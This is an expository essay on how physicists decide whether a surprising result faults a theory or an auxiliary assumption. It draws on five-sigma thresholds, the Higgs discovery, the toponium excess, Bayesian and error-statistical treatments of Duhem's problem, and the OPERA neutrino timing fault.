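At three sigma the exponential is 0.011. If τ is 1,000 times σ, the Bayes factor is 11, so the data support the accepted theory even though the p-value counts against it. This happens because the rival theory spreads its probability over such a wide range of effect sizes that a small deviation is improbable under it too. At five sigma, τ would have to be about 270,000 times σ for the data to favour the accepted theory. Because σ shrinks as data accumulate, a fixed threshold becomes too lenient for very large data sets. But the Bayes factor is not a neutral replacement, because it depends on τ, which Cousins calls arbitrary or personal. Cousins concludes that statisticians have not agreed on a neutral replacement, and that experienced physicists do not apply five sigma automatically but also consider the measured size of the effect and how plausible it was.

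*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons 2013) gives a simpler example. Background alone should produce 1 event, and background with a new particle should produce 10. An experiment finds 10, a surplus of 5.2 sigma that strongly favours the particle. With ten times as much data, the predictions are 10 and 100, and the experiment finds 31. That is 5.3 sigma above background, yet the data are about a hundred million times more probable under background alone than with the particle. Because 31 events fit neither hypothesis, a physicist would suspect that one of the assumptions was wrong. If the true background were 20, for example, the surplus would be only 2.2 sigma.

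Lyons would therefore vary the threshold with the claim, and suggests values such as these to provoke discussion.

| Claim | Surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic uncertainties matter | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | None | No | 3 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | From unknown mass | Medium | 5 |
| Supersymmetry (a partner for every known particle) | Yes | Very large | Yes | 7 |
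| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | None | Yes | More than 8 |

There is a strong case against using one threshold for every claim. The Standard Model predicts single top quarks, so it makes little sense to demand as much evidence for them as for a breach of relativity. Grosso and colleagues, who include Lyons, now propose 3.5 sigma for confirming a predicted process and three sigma for anomalies that merit a second search on fresh data. But varying the threshold requires physicists to judge how surprising a claim is. If they could do this after seeing a surplus of events, they would regain the freedom that blinding takes away, so they would have to fix the thresholds in advance too.

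### Assumptions that a fixed rule leaves open

Fixing the rules in advance prevents analysts from adjusting the cuts, the method of estimating the background, the range of masses they search, the threshold and similar choices to suit the result. It does not make their other assumptions true. If analysts have the wrong ratio between a control sample and the signal region, a blind analysis will still give the wrong background. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the experimenter's bias. Blinding would not have removed the misidentified pions and kaons from LHCb's electron sample.

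After unblinding, physicists can therefore still blame a result on the detector, the simulation, the background rates or the calculation of the theory's prediction. A high threshold gives some protection against errors in these. Lyons points out that if systematic uncertainties dominate and physicists have underestimated them by a factor of two, five sigma is really 2.5. But *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that, after a reasonable correction for the look-elsewhere effect, chance stops being the main worry at around three sigma. Beyond that, the question is whether the surplus comes from new physics or from an uncontrolled error, and a larger number of sigma does not answer it.

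Lyons passes on a more useful check from Cousins, which is to calculate how large the systematic uncertainty would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma. Suppose an experiment finds 180 events on an expected background of 100. If physicists knew the background exactly, the surplus would be eight sigma by the quick formula. The significance would fall to five sigma if the background were uncertain by about 12 events. The physicists can then investigate whether a 12 per cent error is plausible by using control samples rather than the surplus itself.

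## Comparing two theories under the same assumptions

Physicists can often choose between two theories even when some doubts about the simulation or the background remain, provided they use the same assumptions to calculate both predictions. Mättig, a particle physicist, and Stöltzner, a philosopher, explain how this works in their study of the discovery of the Higgs boson.

### The schema and its probabilistic version

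Suppose that a theory T₁ and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together predict P₁, and that the observation O agrees with it:

T₁, A₁, A₂, A₃, …, Aₙ → P₁ (O agrees)

Duhem's difficulty is that a rival theory T₂ can lead to the same prediction if someone replaces an assumption, here A₃, with a different one, A₃*:

T₂, A₁, A₂, A₃*, …, Aₙ → P₁ (O agrees)

Anyone who prefers T₂ now needs A₃* to be true. But physicists have tested A₃ under many conditions, in some cases before they built the experiment, and those tests exclude A₃*. With the original assumptions, T₂ predicts something else:

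T₂, A₁, A₂, A₃, …, Aₙ → P₂ (O disagrees)

The observation therefore favours T₁ over T₂. The arrows are not strict deductions, because physicists know the theories and assumptions only to within some uncertainty. Each prediction is a range, Pᵢ ± δᵢ, and the observation has some probability pᵢ if Tᵢ is right. Duhem's problem then returns, because even a tiny pᵢ does not rule out Tᵢ.

Mättig and Stöltzner add two conditions. Physicists must test the sizes of the uncertainties as well as the assumptions, since an underestimated uncertainty makes an excess look more significant than it is. They also need a convention, such as the five-sigma rule, for how improbable a result must be before they reject a theory. Without such a convention, someone could keep T₂ even if p₂ were 10⁻⁴⁰.

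The schema is weakest at the step that excludes A₃*. Tests under other conditions justify that step only if A₃ also holds in the experiment itself. For example, LHCb's electron requirements passed tests on J/ψ decays but let misidentified particles into the rare-decay sample. The schema also replaces one assumption at a time, whereas a defender of T₂ could change twenty of them slightly. A profile likelihood fit covers that case because it varies all the nuisance parameters together and penalizes each shift.

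### When an error in a shared assumption matters

Using the same assumptions for both theories is fair to both, but an error in those assumptions can still favor the wrong theory. Suppose T₁ predicts that a new particle adds 50 events to a background of 100, and T₂ predicts no such particle. The predicted counts are 150 and 100, and the experiment finds 150. If the background is really 150, the correct predictions are 200 and 150, and T₂ was right. The error lowered both predictions by 50, so the gap between them stayed the same, but it did not change the observed count, which therefore matched T₁'s incorrect prediction.

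An error of this kind can mislead physicists only if its effect on the data resembles the difference between the two theories. If T₁ predicts a particle that would appear as a narrow bump in a distribution of masses, and the background is smooth, analysts can measure the background on both sides of the bump. If their background estimate is 10 per cent too low everywhere, they can see the discrepancy there and correct it for both theories. An error could imitate the particle only by producing a similar bump at the predicted mass. Ratios such as R_K also reduce the risk, because an error that changes the numerator and denominator in the same proportion cancels.

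The same error can be harmless in one comparison and serious in another. A 5 per cent error in the luminosity cannot create a bump, so it cannot be used to argue that a particle does not exist. But it looks exactly like a 5 per cent difference in how often the particle is produced, which may be the only difference between two theories that both include it. The Higgs discovery involved both types of comparison.

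### The search for the Higgs boson

The Standard Model's description of the electromagnetic and weak forces relies on a symmetry that would leave the carriers of both forces without mass. The photon has no mass, but the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, are heavy. Simply adding their masses to the equations makes the theory inconsistent. In the 1960s, theorists solved this by adding a field that fills space and gives particles mass by interacting with them. The Higgs boson is the particle associated with this field, and it is the only particle in the Standard Model without spin.

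The theory required the mass of the Higgs boson to be below about 800 GeV but did not otherwise predict it. For any given mass, it predicted how often collisions would produce the particle and how it would decay, so experimenters knew what to look for. LEP, the electron-positron collider that ran at CERN from 1989, would have found a Higgs boson of 114.4 GeV or less. Precise LEP measurements of the W and Z, whose properties depend slightly on the Higgs mass, pointed to a value below 157 GeV. The Tevatron collider at Fermilab excluded a small range around 160 GeV, and early LHC data excluded 200 to 600 GeV.

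In December 2011 ATLAS and CMS both reported a small excess near 126 GeV, and on 4 July 2012 they announced the discovery. The clearest evidence came from two decay channels. In one, the Higgs boson decays into two photons, which show up as a bump on a large, smooth background. In the other, it decays into two Z bosons, each of which produces a pair of electrons or muons. This decay is rare but has little background. Two Z bosons normally have a combined mass of 182 GeV, so at least one of them must have much less than its usual mass.

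ATLAS found a local significance of 5.9 sigma, and *The missing piece of the puzzle* (Franklin, 2017) describes the CMS result as a five-sigma effect. The two detectors measure photon energies differently, ATLAS with layers of lead and liquid argon and CMS with crystals, so they are unlikely to share a fault in that measurement. But they share the proton beams and many theoretical calculations.

The schema works well when T₁ is the Standard Model with a Higgs boson of about 125 GeV and T₂ is the same theory without one. Saving T₂ would require an assumption A₃* under which ordinary collisions produce a surplus at the same mass, in both channels and in both detectors. No test of the backgrounds or the calibration supports such an assumption.

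### The rivals that survived

The collaborations were cautious about what they had found. According to Franklin, the CMS paper's title announced "a new boson" and the ATLAS paper's title announced "a new particle", found in the search for the Standard Model Higgs boson.

Mättig and Stöltzner report that the discovery strongly disfavoured whole families of theories. Among them were models with no Higgs boson at all and models that treat the Higgs as part of a force field, a proposal known as Higgs-gauge unification. Theories that contained a similar particle survived:

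- In an extended Higgs sector there are several Higgs bosons, for example five if the field has twice as many components.
- Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, needs at least five Higgs bosons, and the usual versions require one of them to be lighter than about 130 GeV.
- In composite models the Higgs boson consists of smaller parts. The earliest such model, technicolour, was already in trouble with other measurements.

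These theories have adjustable parameters, and for some values they predict a particle so similar to the Standard Model's that physicists could not distinguish the two using the 2012 data. In those cases the schema cannot be used to choose between the theories, even though the assumptions are shared, because P₁ and P₂ differ by less than their uncertainties. The data did rule out some parameter values for each rival theory.

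Chall, King and colleagues argue in *From a boson to the standard model Higgs* that the discovery of the Higgs boson arguably confirmed some rivals more than the Standard Model. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that before the discovery the Standard Model allowed any mass from 114.4 to 157 GeV with equal probability, and supersymmetry any mass from 114.4 to 130 GeV. A particle at 125 GeV is then 2.7 times as probable under supersymmetry, because its range is narrower. But supersymmetry also predicts partner particles, and the LHC had found none. Chall and colleagues conclude that a purely logical comparison cannot explain why most physicists took the discovery as a victory for the Standard Model.

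Later measurements of the new particle's spin, mass and decays have agreed with the Standard Model, but some rival theories are also compatible with them. In 2025 CMS assigned an uncertainty of 11 to 12 per cent to the strength of the Higgs boson's interaction with the top quark, and in 2026 ATLAS used 10 per cent. The experiments therefore cannot yet distinguish the Standard Model from a rival that predicts an interaction two or three per cent stronger or weaker.

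### What physicists believed before and after

Mättig and Stöltzner also asked physicists what they expected. In August 2011, and again in September 2012, two months after the announcement, they emailed questionnaires to about 15,000 authors in a database of particle physics papers. They received 1,435 replies the first time and 903 the second, and they or their colleagues interviewed a few physicists in each round.

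In 2011, about 41 per cent of the theorists surveyed and 36 per cent of the experimentalists put the chance that the LHC would find the Standard Model Higgs boson at 60 per cent or more, while about a third of each group put it at 40 per cent or less. In 2012, 63 per cent of both groups agreed at least somewhat that the LHC would confirm the simplest version, with a single Higgs boson, but only about a fifth agreed fully. About 30 per cent expected a more complicated set of Higgs bosons, and about 10 per cent expected some other explanation of mass.

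The questionnaires also asked which theory was most likely to explain any new physics at the LHC. The table gives the main answers related to the origin of mass, in per cent.

| Theory | Theorists, 2011 | Theorists, 2012 | Experimentalists, 2011 | Experimentalists, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersymmetry | 23 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Extended Higgs sector | 10 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Mass from a new strong force, with a composite Higgs | 16 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

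When physicists were asked which theory they preferred, regardless of what the LHC might find, 14 per cent of theorists still chose a new strong force in 2012, compared with 19 per cent in 2011. Some of them evidently liked the idea without being equally confident that it was true.

The surveys had low response rates, 10 per cent in 2011 and 6 per cent in 2012. Doctoral students make up about a third of the LHC experiments but were less than 5 per cent of the respondents. The replies were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether individuals changed their minds or different people answered. The rise from about 40 to 63 per cent is only a rough guide because the question also changed. In 2011 physicists gave a probability of finding the particle, while in 2012 they said how far they agreed that the LHC would confirm the simplest version. Mättig and Stöltzner did not aim for a representative sample,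 although the respondents' regions and the balance of theorists and experimentalists roughly matched the field.

Even so, the replies make it hard to argue that physicists accepted the particle only because they had always expected it. One experimentalist interviewed in 2011 called the Higgs "a totally ad hoc thing". Mättig and Stöltzner regard the discovery as a crucial experiment, in a looser sense than Duhem's, partly because it quickly changed the direction of research.

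### An excess of top-quark pairs

The schema is harder to apply when the doubtful assumption concerns the effect that separates the rival theories. The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle, at about 172.5 GeV, so it takes about 345 GeV to make one together with its antiparticle. It decays in about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds, before it can combine with other quarks into ordinary particles. Just above this threshold, however, the top and antitop move apart slowly and can attract each other strongly. Theorists have calculated since the 1980s that the pair should briefly form a quasi-bound state, toponium, about 2 GeV below the threshold. Because toponium decays about as fast as it forms, it should appear as a broad surplus of pairs, not a sharp peak.

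Physicists usually calculate the production rate of top-quark pairs as a series in powers of α, the strength of the strong force, and stop after a few terms. For slow pairs, the series also contains powers of α/v, where v is the quarks' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 350 GeV, v is about 0.17 and α is about 0.14, so α/v is about 0.8 and each of these terms is not much smaller than the one before. Theorists need a separate method for slow particles to add them all up. The conference paper *ATLAS and CMS measurements of the tt̄ cross section* (2026) notes that the standard simulations available to the two collaborations left toponium out.

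The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Observation of a pseudoscalar excess at the top quark pair production threshold*, compared such a simulation with measured pairs in which both quarks produced an electron or a muon. There were more events near the threshold than the simulation predicted, with a significance of over five sigma. The excess corresponds to 8.8 picobarns, about one per cent of all top pairs. The angles between the electrons and muons showed that the quarks' spins pointed in opposite directions, as in a pseudoscalar, a spinless state that changes sign in a mirror. Toponium produced by two gluons should be mostly of this kind. ATLAS reported the excess later in 2025. *Observation of a cross-section enhancement near the tt̄ production threshold* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) gives 9.3 picobarns and a significance of over eight sigma.

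The schema does exclude one explanation, that the standard simulation can be kept, with no toponium and no new particle, by adjusting other assumptions. When CMS fitted the data on that basis, two assumptions moved far from their expected values: the strength of the Higgs boson's interaction with the top quark and the way of combining two sets of corrections. The fit still did not reproduce the angles. With toponium included, no assumption moved by more than one sigma.

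ATLAS found the same with a different simulation of the top quarks' decays. That simulation adds events fairly evenly between 300 and 500 GeV, while toponium adds them mainly at the lower end, so ATLAS could tell the two effects apart in the fit. On a scale where 1 is the best possible fit, ATLAS obtained 0.98 with toponium and less than 0.00001 without it.

### A bound state or a new particle

The excess could also come from a new pseudoscalar boson with a mass close to 345 GeV. Several theories predict such a particle, including versions of the extended Higgs sector that the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson did not rule out. CMS found the excess during a general search for spinless particles of this type, and it simulated toponium as a single pseudoscalar particle with a mass of 343 GeV and a width of 2.8 GeV. Near the threshold, the mass resolution is about 15 per cent at CMS and 22 per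 cent at ATLAS, or roughly 50 to 75 GeV. Toponium's binding energy of 2 GeV is far too small to see at that resolution, so the two explanations predict nearly the same data.

The size of the excess could distinguish the two readings. The strong force acts on top quarks whether or not a new boson exists, so both readings have to include its attraction, and the boson would account for any remaining excess. Physicists therefore need to know how large the toponium contribution should be. ATLAS used a calculated value of 6.43 picobarns, for which no uncertainty is yet available, and its measured value is 45 per cent higher. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) adds that the standard calculation already includes part of the toponium effect, so 6.43 picobarns is not a prediction of the excess over that calculation.

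The measured size also depends on the model of toponium. One model treats it as a single particle. The other reweights simulated top pairs according to the calculated attraction between the two quarks, but applies only below 350 GeV. *Threshold Top-Quark Pair-Production* (2026) finds that such effects change the distribution of masses up to about 400 GeV. The CMS Collaboration has since confirmed the excess at 6.1 sigma in events with jets and one electron or muon (*Observation of an excess at the top quark pair production threshold*, 2026). The table uses Baer and Barger's compilation.

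| Analysis | Model of toponium | Excess in picobarns |
|---|---|---|
| CMS, two electrons or muons | Single particle | 8.8 (+1.2, −1.4) |
| ATLAS, two electrons or muons | Single particle | 13.1 (+1.9, −1.7) |
| ATLAS, two electrons or muons | Reweighted pairs | 9.3 (+1.4, −1.3) |
| CMS, one electron or muon | Single particle | 5.1 ± 0.9 |
| CMS, one electron or muon | Reweighted pairs | 2.8 ± 0.5 |

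The result also depends on the simulation of ordinary top pairs. CMS obtained between 6.6 and 9.8 picobarns from its two-lepton data with four different simulations. The choice of toponium model explains part of the spread in the table, but ATLAS and CMS found 9.3 and 2.8 picobarns with the same model. If their errors are independent, these results differ by more than four sigma, which suggests that at least one analysis contains an error larger than its stated uncertainty. The significance of each excess does not show this disagreement, because all the analyses find too many events.

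Newer simulations include the threshold effects. Desai and Jackson (2026), in *Statistical analysis of the excess of events at the tt̄ threshold*, compared several of them with published distributions of electrons and muons, and found that they fitted most of the distributions better than simulations without these effects. This is useful but limited support for toponium, because the comparison left out the theoretical uncertainties, which are the ones in dispute, and the simulations used different values for the top quark's mass. Desai and Jackson did not test a new boson. In October 2026 the CMS Collaboration's *CMS at TOP 2026* (2026) reported some differences between the predicted and measured spins of top quarks, so the simulation of ordinary pairs may need further work.

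As of late November 2026, Baer and Barger think the spin pattern matches toponium but do not rule out an additional boson. Toponium is the better explanation for now because the Standard Model already implies it, with the observed spin and roughly the observed size, whereas a new boson's mass would have to be close to twice the top quark's by coincidence. But this argument depends on how plausible each explanation is, which comparing their predictions does not show.

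The schema requires tests of the threshold calculation that do not use the disputed excess. Measurements of the bound states of charm and bottom quarks provide some, although those quarks live much longer than top quarks. A future electron-positron collider could provide a closer test by scanning its collision energy across the threshold. Such collisions mainly produce a different toponium state, with spin one, and a new pseudoscalar should contribute very little. If the calculation correctly predicted the rate there, physicists would have more reason to trust it at the LHC, and could then ask whether a new particle was still needed to explain any of the excess.

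## Deciding whether the theory or an assumption is at fault

The case for toponium over a new boson rests partly on a judgement of plausibility. Bayesians express such judgements as probabilities, and some think this solves Duhem's problem. The philosopher Jon Dorling published the standard treatment in 1979. It starts from the probabilities a scientist would give the theory and the assumption before knowing the result, and calculates how far each probability should fall when the prediction fails.

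### Dorling's calculation

Dorling's example concerns the Moon, which appeared to be speeding up very gradually in its orbit. Laplace calculated from Newton's theory that it should do so at about the observed rate, and scientists saw this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. That prediction also assumed that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. If the tides lengthen the day, and astronomers measure time in days, the Moon will seem to speed up. Astronomers dropped the assumption and kept Newton's theory.

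Dorling thought that a typical astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, and treated the two as independent. The table lists the four combinations. The last column gives the probability of each combination multiplied by the probability that it would produce the observed speeding-up.

| Theory | Assumption | Probability beforehand | Probability of the result | Product |
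|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. The theory is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.018 / 0.02006, or 0.897. The assumption is true in the first and third rows, so its new probability is 0.00006 / 0.02006, or 0.003. The failed prediction hardly changes the probability of the theory but leaves the assumption almost certainly false, which matches the historical outcome.

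Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explains where the small probabilities come from. If some unknown influence disturbs the Earth's rotation, the chance that the effect has the right direction and lies within ten per cent of the right size is about 0.05. If the assumption is true, a rival to Newton's theory must explain the result by itself. Most of the serious rivals had equations that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, which allow no lasting acceleration. Dorling guessed that astronomers would have given about 2 per cent of their belief in rivals to theories that did allow it, and 2 per cent of 0.05 is 0.001.

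This last number largely decides the outcome. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Probability of the result if only the assumption is true | Theory afterwards | Assumption afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the last row, a rival theory that accounts for much of the doubt about Newton's theory predicts the result fairly well. The probability of Newton's theory then falls from 0.9 to 0.36, while the probability of the assumption doesn't change, because the result is now equally probable whether the assumption is true or false.

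Dorling shows that a failed prediction often counts more heavily against the hypothesis that was more probable at the start. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, and the rivals are as poor as in the Moon case, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption falls to 0.07. To judge whether a failed prediction threatens a theory, a physicist should therefore first ask whether any serious rival gave reason to expect the result.

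A failed prediction can even support a theory. Physicists had explained magnetism by tiny circulating electric currents, but the effect that Einstein and de Haas looked for turned out to differ by a factor of two from what this theory implied. Dorling points out that a false theory would have come so close only by a remarkable coincidence. Suppose the odds against some unknown extra cause are 1,000 to 1, and the observed value has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the theory is false. If the theory together with an unknown cause makes that value nearly certain, the odds on the theory rise tenfold. But "nearly certain" is generous, since an unknown cause could have changed the effect by many other amounts. If the theory and an unknown cause give the observed value a probability of only 0.1, the odds on the theory do not change.

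### The effect of the refutation alone

A result usually does more than show that the theory and the assumption are not both true. It may have a particular size or direction that fits one of them better. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed separating the two effects and calculating only what follows from the refutation. For a theory T and an assumption A,

new P(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A|T)) / (1 − P(A|T) × P(T))

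where P(A|T) is the probability of the assumption if the theory is true. The top line is the probability that the theory is true and the assumption false, and the bottom line is the probability that they are not both true. With Dorling's starting values, the theory falls to 0.36 / 0.46, or 0.78, and the assumption to 0.06 / 0.46, or 0.13. These are the values in the middle row of the table above, where the result is equally probable under all three surviving combinations and so reveals nothing beyond the refutation.

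Strevens concludes that a theory should be tested with the most probable assumptions available. If the theory and the assumption both start with a probability of 0.6, a failed prediction lowers each to 0.375. If the assumption instead starts at 0.99, the same failure lowers the theory to about 0.015. This is a good reason to check the assumptions separately before the main test.

Fitelson and Waterman objected that Strevens's formula ignores the evidence. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger 2018) retells their counterexample. In it, the theory is that the winning lottery ticket is one of numbers 1 to 5 or number 11, and the assumption is that it is one of numbers 4 to 9. Each covers six tickets, so they start out equally probable. Someone then learns that the winner is one of numbers 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This rules out 4 and 5, the only tickets on which both hypotheses are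 true, and the formula treats the two hypotheses alike. But three of the seven remaining tickets fit the theory and four fit the assumption, so their probabilities are now 3/7 and 4/7.

Strevens replied that this misreads the claim, because the formula is meant to give only the part of the effect that comes from the refutation. The news about the lottery also excludes number 11, which counts against the theory separately. The reply is correct, but it limits the formula's use. In physics, the result nearly always contains further information that physicists should not ignore, such as the angles between the electrons and muons in the top-quark excess. Dietrich and Honenberger conclude that every proposed solution to Duhem's problem works by adding information that the logic of the failed test does not contain. They take this as a reason to prefer solutions that can use many kinds of information.

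### Mayo's severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks Dorling's method does not solve the problem. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls it a homework problem, in which the solver looks for probabilities that reproduce a verdict scientists have already reached. Exchanging the theory and the assumption throughout the calculation gives the opposite verdict. With Dorling's starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, exchanging those numbers alone is not enough. One must also reverse the belief about which of the two would explain the result if it were false. That belief is partly open to investigation, since astronomers can study how strongly the tides slow the Earth.

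Mayo also doubts that anyone can say what odds a nineteenth-century astronomer would have given on the Moon's speeding-up before it was discovered. Dorling partly answers this criticism by varying the starting values and showing that most of the blame still falls on the assumption over a wide range of them. He also estimates that only 2 per cent of the belief in rival theories belongs to those that could explain the result. This estimate matters more and is harder to check.

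Elliott Sober shows how physicists can sometimes measure the probability of a result under a given hypothesis instead of guessing it. In an example described by Dietrich and Honenberger, a researcher looks at a cell through one of two microscopes, without knowing which, and the cell appears unstained. Earlier trials on cells of known type showed that stained cells appear unstained 6 per cent of the time with one microscope and 14 per cent with the other. Unstained cells appear unstained 98 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively. The observation is therefore at least seven times as probable if the cell is unstained than if it is stained, but it gives little evidence about which microscope the researcher used. Physicists do something similar when they measure efficiencies with particles they have already identified. They cannot measure the probability of a result if relativity is false in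 this way, because they cannot run trials in worlds where relativity is false.

Mayo's own method, error statistics, tests hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo 1997), a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Physicists can apply this to one possible error at a time, just as a doctor can test for a throat infection without estimating the probability of every other illness. Mayo uses this example to answer Duhem's comparison between the physicist and the doctor.

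The method distinguishes two situations that Dorling's calculation does not. Scientists may lack good evidence that an assumption is true, in which case they cannot fairly blame the theory, or they may have positive evidence that the assumption is false. In the Moon case, the failed prediction alone puts them in the first situation, yet Dorling's probability of 0.003 for the assumption suggests the second. Mayo argues that astronomers needed evidence that the tides actually caused the effect before blaming the tides. Otherwise they would be following a rule of blaming the assumption whenever they cannot think of a good rival theory, even if the assumption is true.

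Mayo illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice the deflection that Newton's did, and the main results favoured Einstein. Defenders of Newton suggested other causes. The physicist Anderson, for example, proposed that the Moon's shadow cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. Critics showed that this required a much larger drop in temperature than anyone had observed. Over about three years, they rejected the other suggestions on similar grounds. Either the proposed cause was too weak, or a version strong enough to explain the deflection would have had other effects that nobody found.

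One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, supported Newton's value instead. The physicist Arthur Eddington, who favoured Einstein's theory, blamed a mirror distorted by the Sun's heat. The observers had noted a serious change of focus at the time, and measuring the deflection required knowing the focus to within about 0.03 millimetres. Historians disagree about whether it was fair to discard these photographs. Mayo argues that the dispute was about the mirror, and that nobody treated Eddington's belief in Einstein's theory as evidence about it.

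A laboratory with a hundred possible errors and a limited budget could not use Mayo's definition of severity to choose which one to test first. Dorling's calculation ranks the errors, and severe tests then decide between them. Judging severity also requires knowing how a test would turn out if the hypothesis were false, which takes further assumptions. Misidentified particles could hardly have made LHCb's J/ψ check fail, although it looked like a demanding test of the whole R_K analysis.

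### Rescues that predict something new

In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos describes scientists as protecting a core of basic laws by changing the assumptions around it. For Lakatos, a change is progressive if it predicts something new, and it succeeds fully if some of the new predictions turn out to be true. A change that only removes the conflict with the evidence is ad hoc. This standard is stricter than Grünbaum's, which requires only that the new assumption explain the failed prediction.

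Adams and Leverrier's proposal of an unseen planet to save Newton's theory was a progressive change, because it led to a prediction of the planet's position, and observers found Neptune there. The proposal of Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but the search for it failed. Reynolds (2018), in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*, describes another attempt to explain Uranus's orbit. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel suggested that the strength of gravity depends on a body's chemical composition, tested this with pendulums of different materials, and dropped the idea when they all behaved alike.

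The rotation of galaxies is a modern case that is harder to judge. Far from a galaxy's centre, beyond most of its visible matter, Newton's theory implies that stars should orbit at a speed of about √(GM/r), where M is the visible mass and r is the distance from the centre. A star four times as far out should therefore move half as fast. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and colleagues found that the speeds stay roughly constant. Most physicists blame the assumption that the visible matter is all there is, and add unseen dark matter. Others change Newton's laws at large distances or small accelerations. Dark matter would affect more than orbital speeds, because its gravity should also bend light from more distant galaxies, and astronomers use this bending to measure it.

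Lakatos's distinction helps scientists decide which rescues deserve more work, but it does not show which hypothesis is false. As Mayo notes, Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any core theory progressively. An ad hoc rescue can also be right. Physicists attributed a missing factor of two in magnetism to an unknown cause. This explanation predicted nothing at first, but relativistic quantum mechanics later supplied the cause.

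### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. The neutrinos travelled 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust, from CERN to a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. Light would cover that distance in a vacuum in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4, a six-sigma effect. OPERA offered no theoretical explanation and asked other physicists to examine the measurement.

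The theory under test was Einstein's special relativity, and the main assumptions concerned the distance, the clocks and the method of matching neutrinos to the protons that produced them. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how these were checked. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in 0.7 nanoseconds. The original satellite-based timing was accurate to about 100 nanoseconds, so the physicists had installed identical receivers and caesium clocks at both ends in 2008. After the Swiss metrology institute calibrated them, the timing at the two sites agreed to about 2 nanoseconds.

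The matching was less direct because each pulse of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. OPERA therefore compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of about 15,000 neutrinos. *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011) questioned this step. Later that autumn, CERN sent pulses only about 3 nanoseconds long so that physicists could time each neutrino separately. Twenty neutrinos arrived 62 nanoseconds early on average. This was a severe test of the matching method, but it used the same clock connections in Gran Sasso, so it could not have revealed a fault in them.

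Most physicists suspected OPERA's apparatus from the start, and a calculation like Dorling's shows why. Suppose a physicist initially gives relativity a probability of 0.9999 and sound timing 0.99. Suppose also that a shift of about the observed size has probability 0.05 if the timing is faulty, and 0.01 if the timing is sound but relativity is false. After the result, the probability of relativity is 0.998 and that of sound timing is 0.002. The low value of 0.01 has some support from a supernova seen in 1987, whose neutrinos matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA measured a difference of about 25 parts in a million, and the supernova's neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, so a rival theory would have had to make the effect depend strongly on energy.

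A physicist who assigned relativity a starting probability of only 0.9 would end at 0.30 for relativity and 0.66 for the timing, and would therefore blame the theory. Such a low starting value is hard to defend given the other evidence for relativity, but the calculation does not rule it out. Neither physicist could learn from the calculation what was wrong with the timing.

During the winter shutdown of the beam, OPERA's physicists found two faults. The optical fibre that carried the satellite time signal to the detector's main clock was not plugged in properly, so the signal reached the clock late and OPERA recorded every neutrino too early. The main clock's oscillator also ran at slightly the wrong frequency, which made the neutrinos seem late by a smaller amount. After correcting both faults, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would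 have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which agrees with the speed of light.

Another detector in the same laboratory provided an independent check. A few energetic muons from cosmic rays pass almost horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and cross both OPERA and the neighbouring LVD detector. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports 306 such muons, recorded between 2007 and 2012, which took about 616 nanoseconds to travel between the detectors. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared different periods and found that OPERA's clock was 73 ± 9 nanoseconds off between August 2008 and December 2011. This is eight sigma from the zero shift expected if OPERA's timing had been stable. The comparison did not depend on the speed of neutrinos or the distance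 to CERN, but it did assume that LVD's own clock had not shifted.

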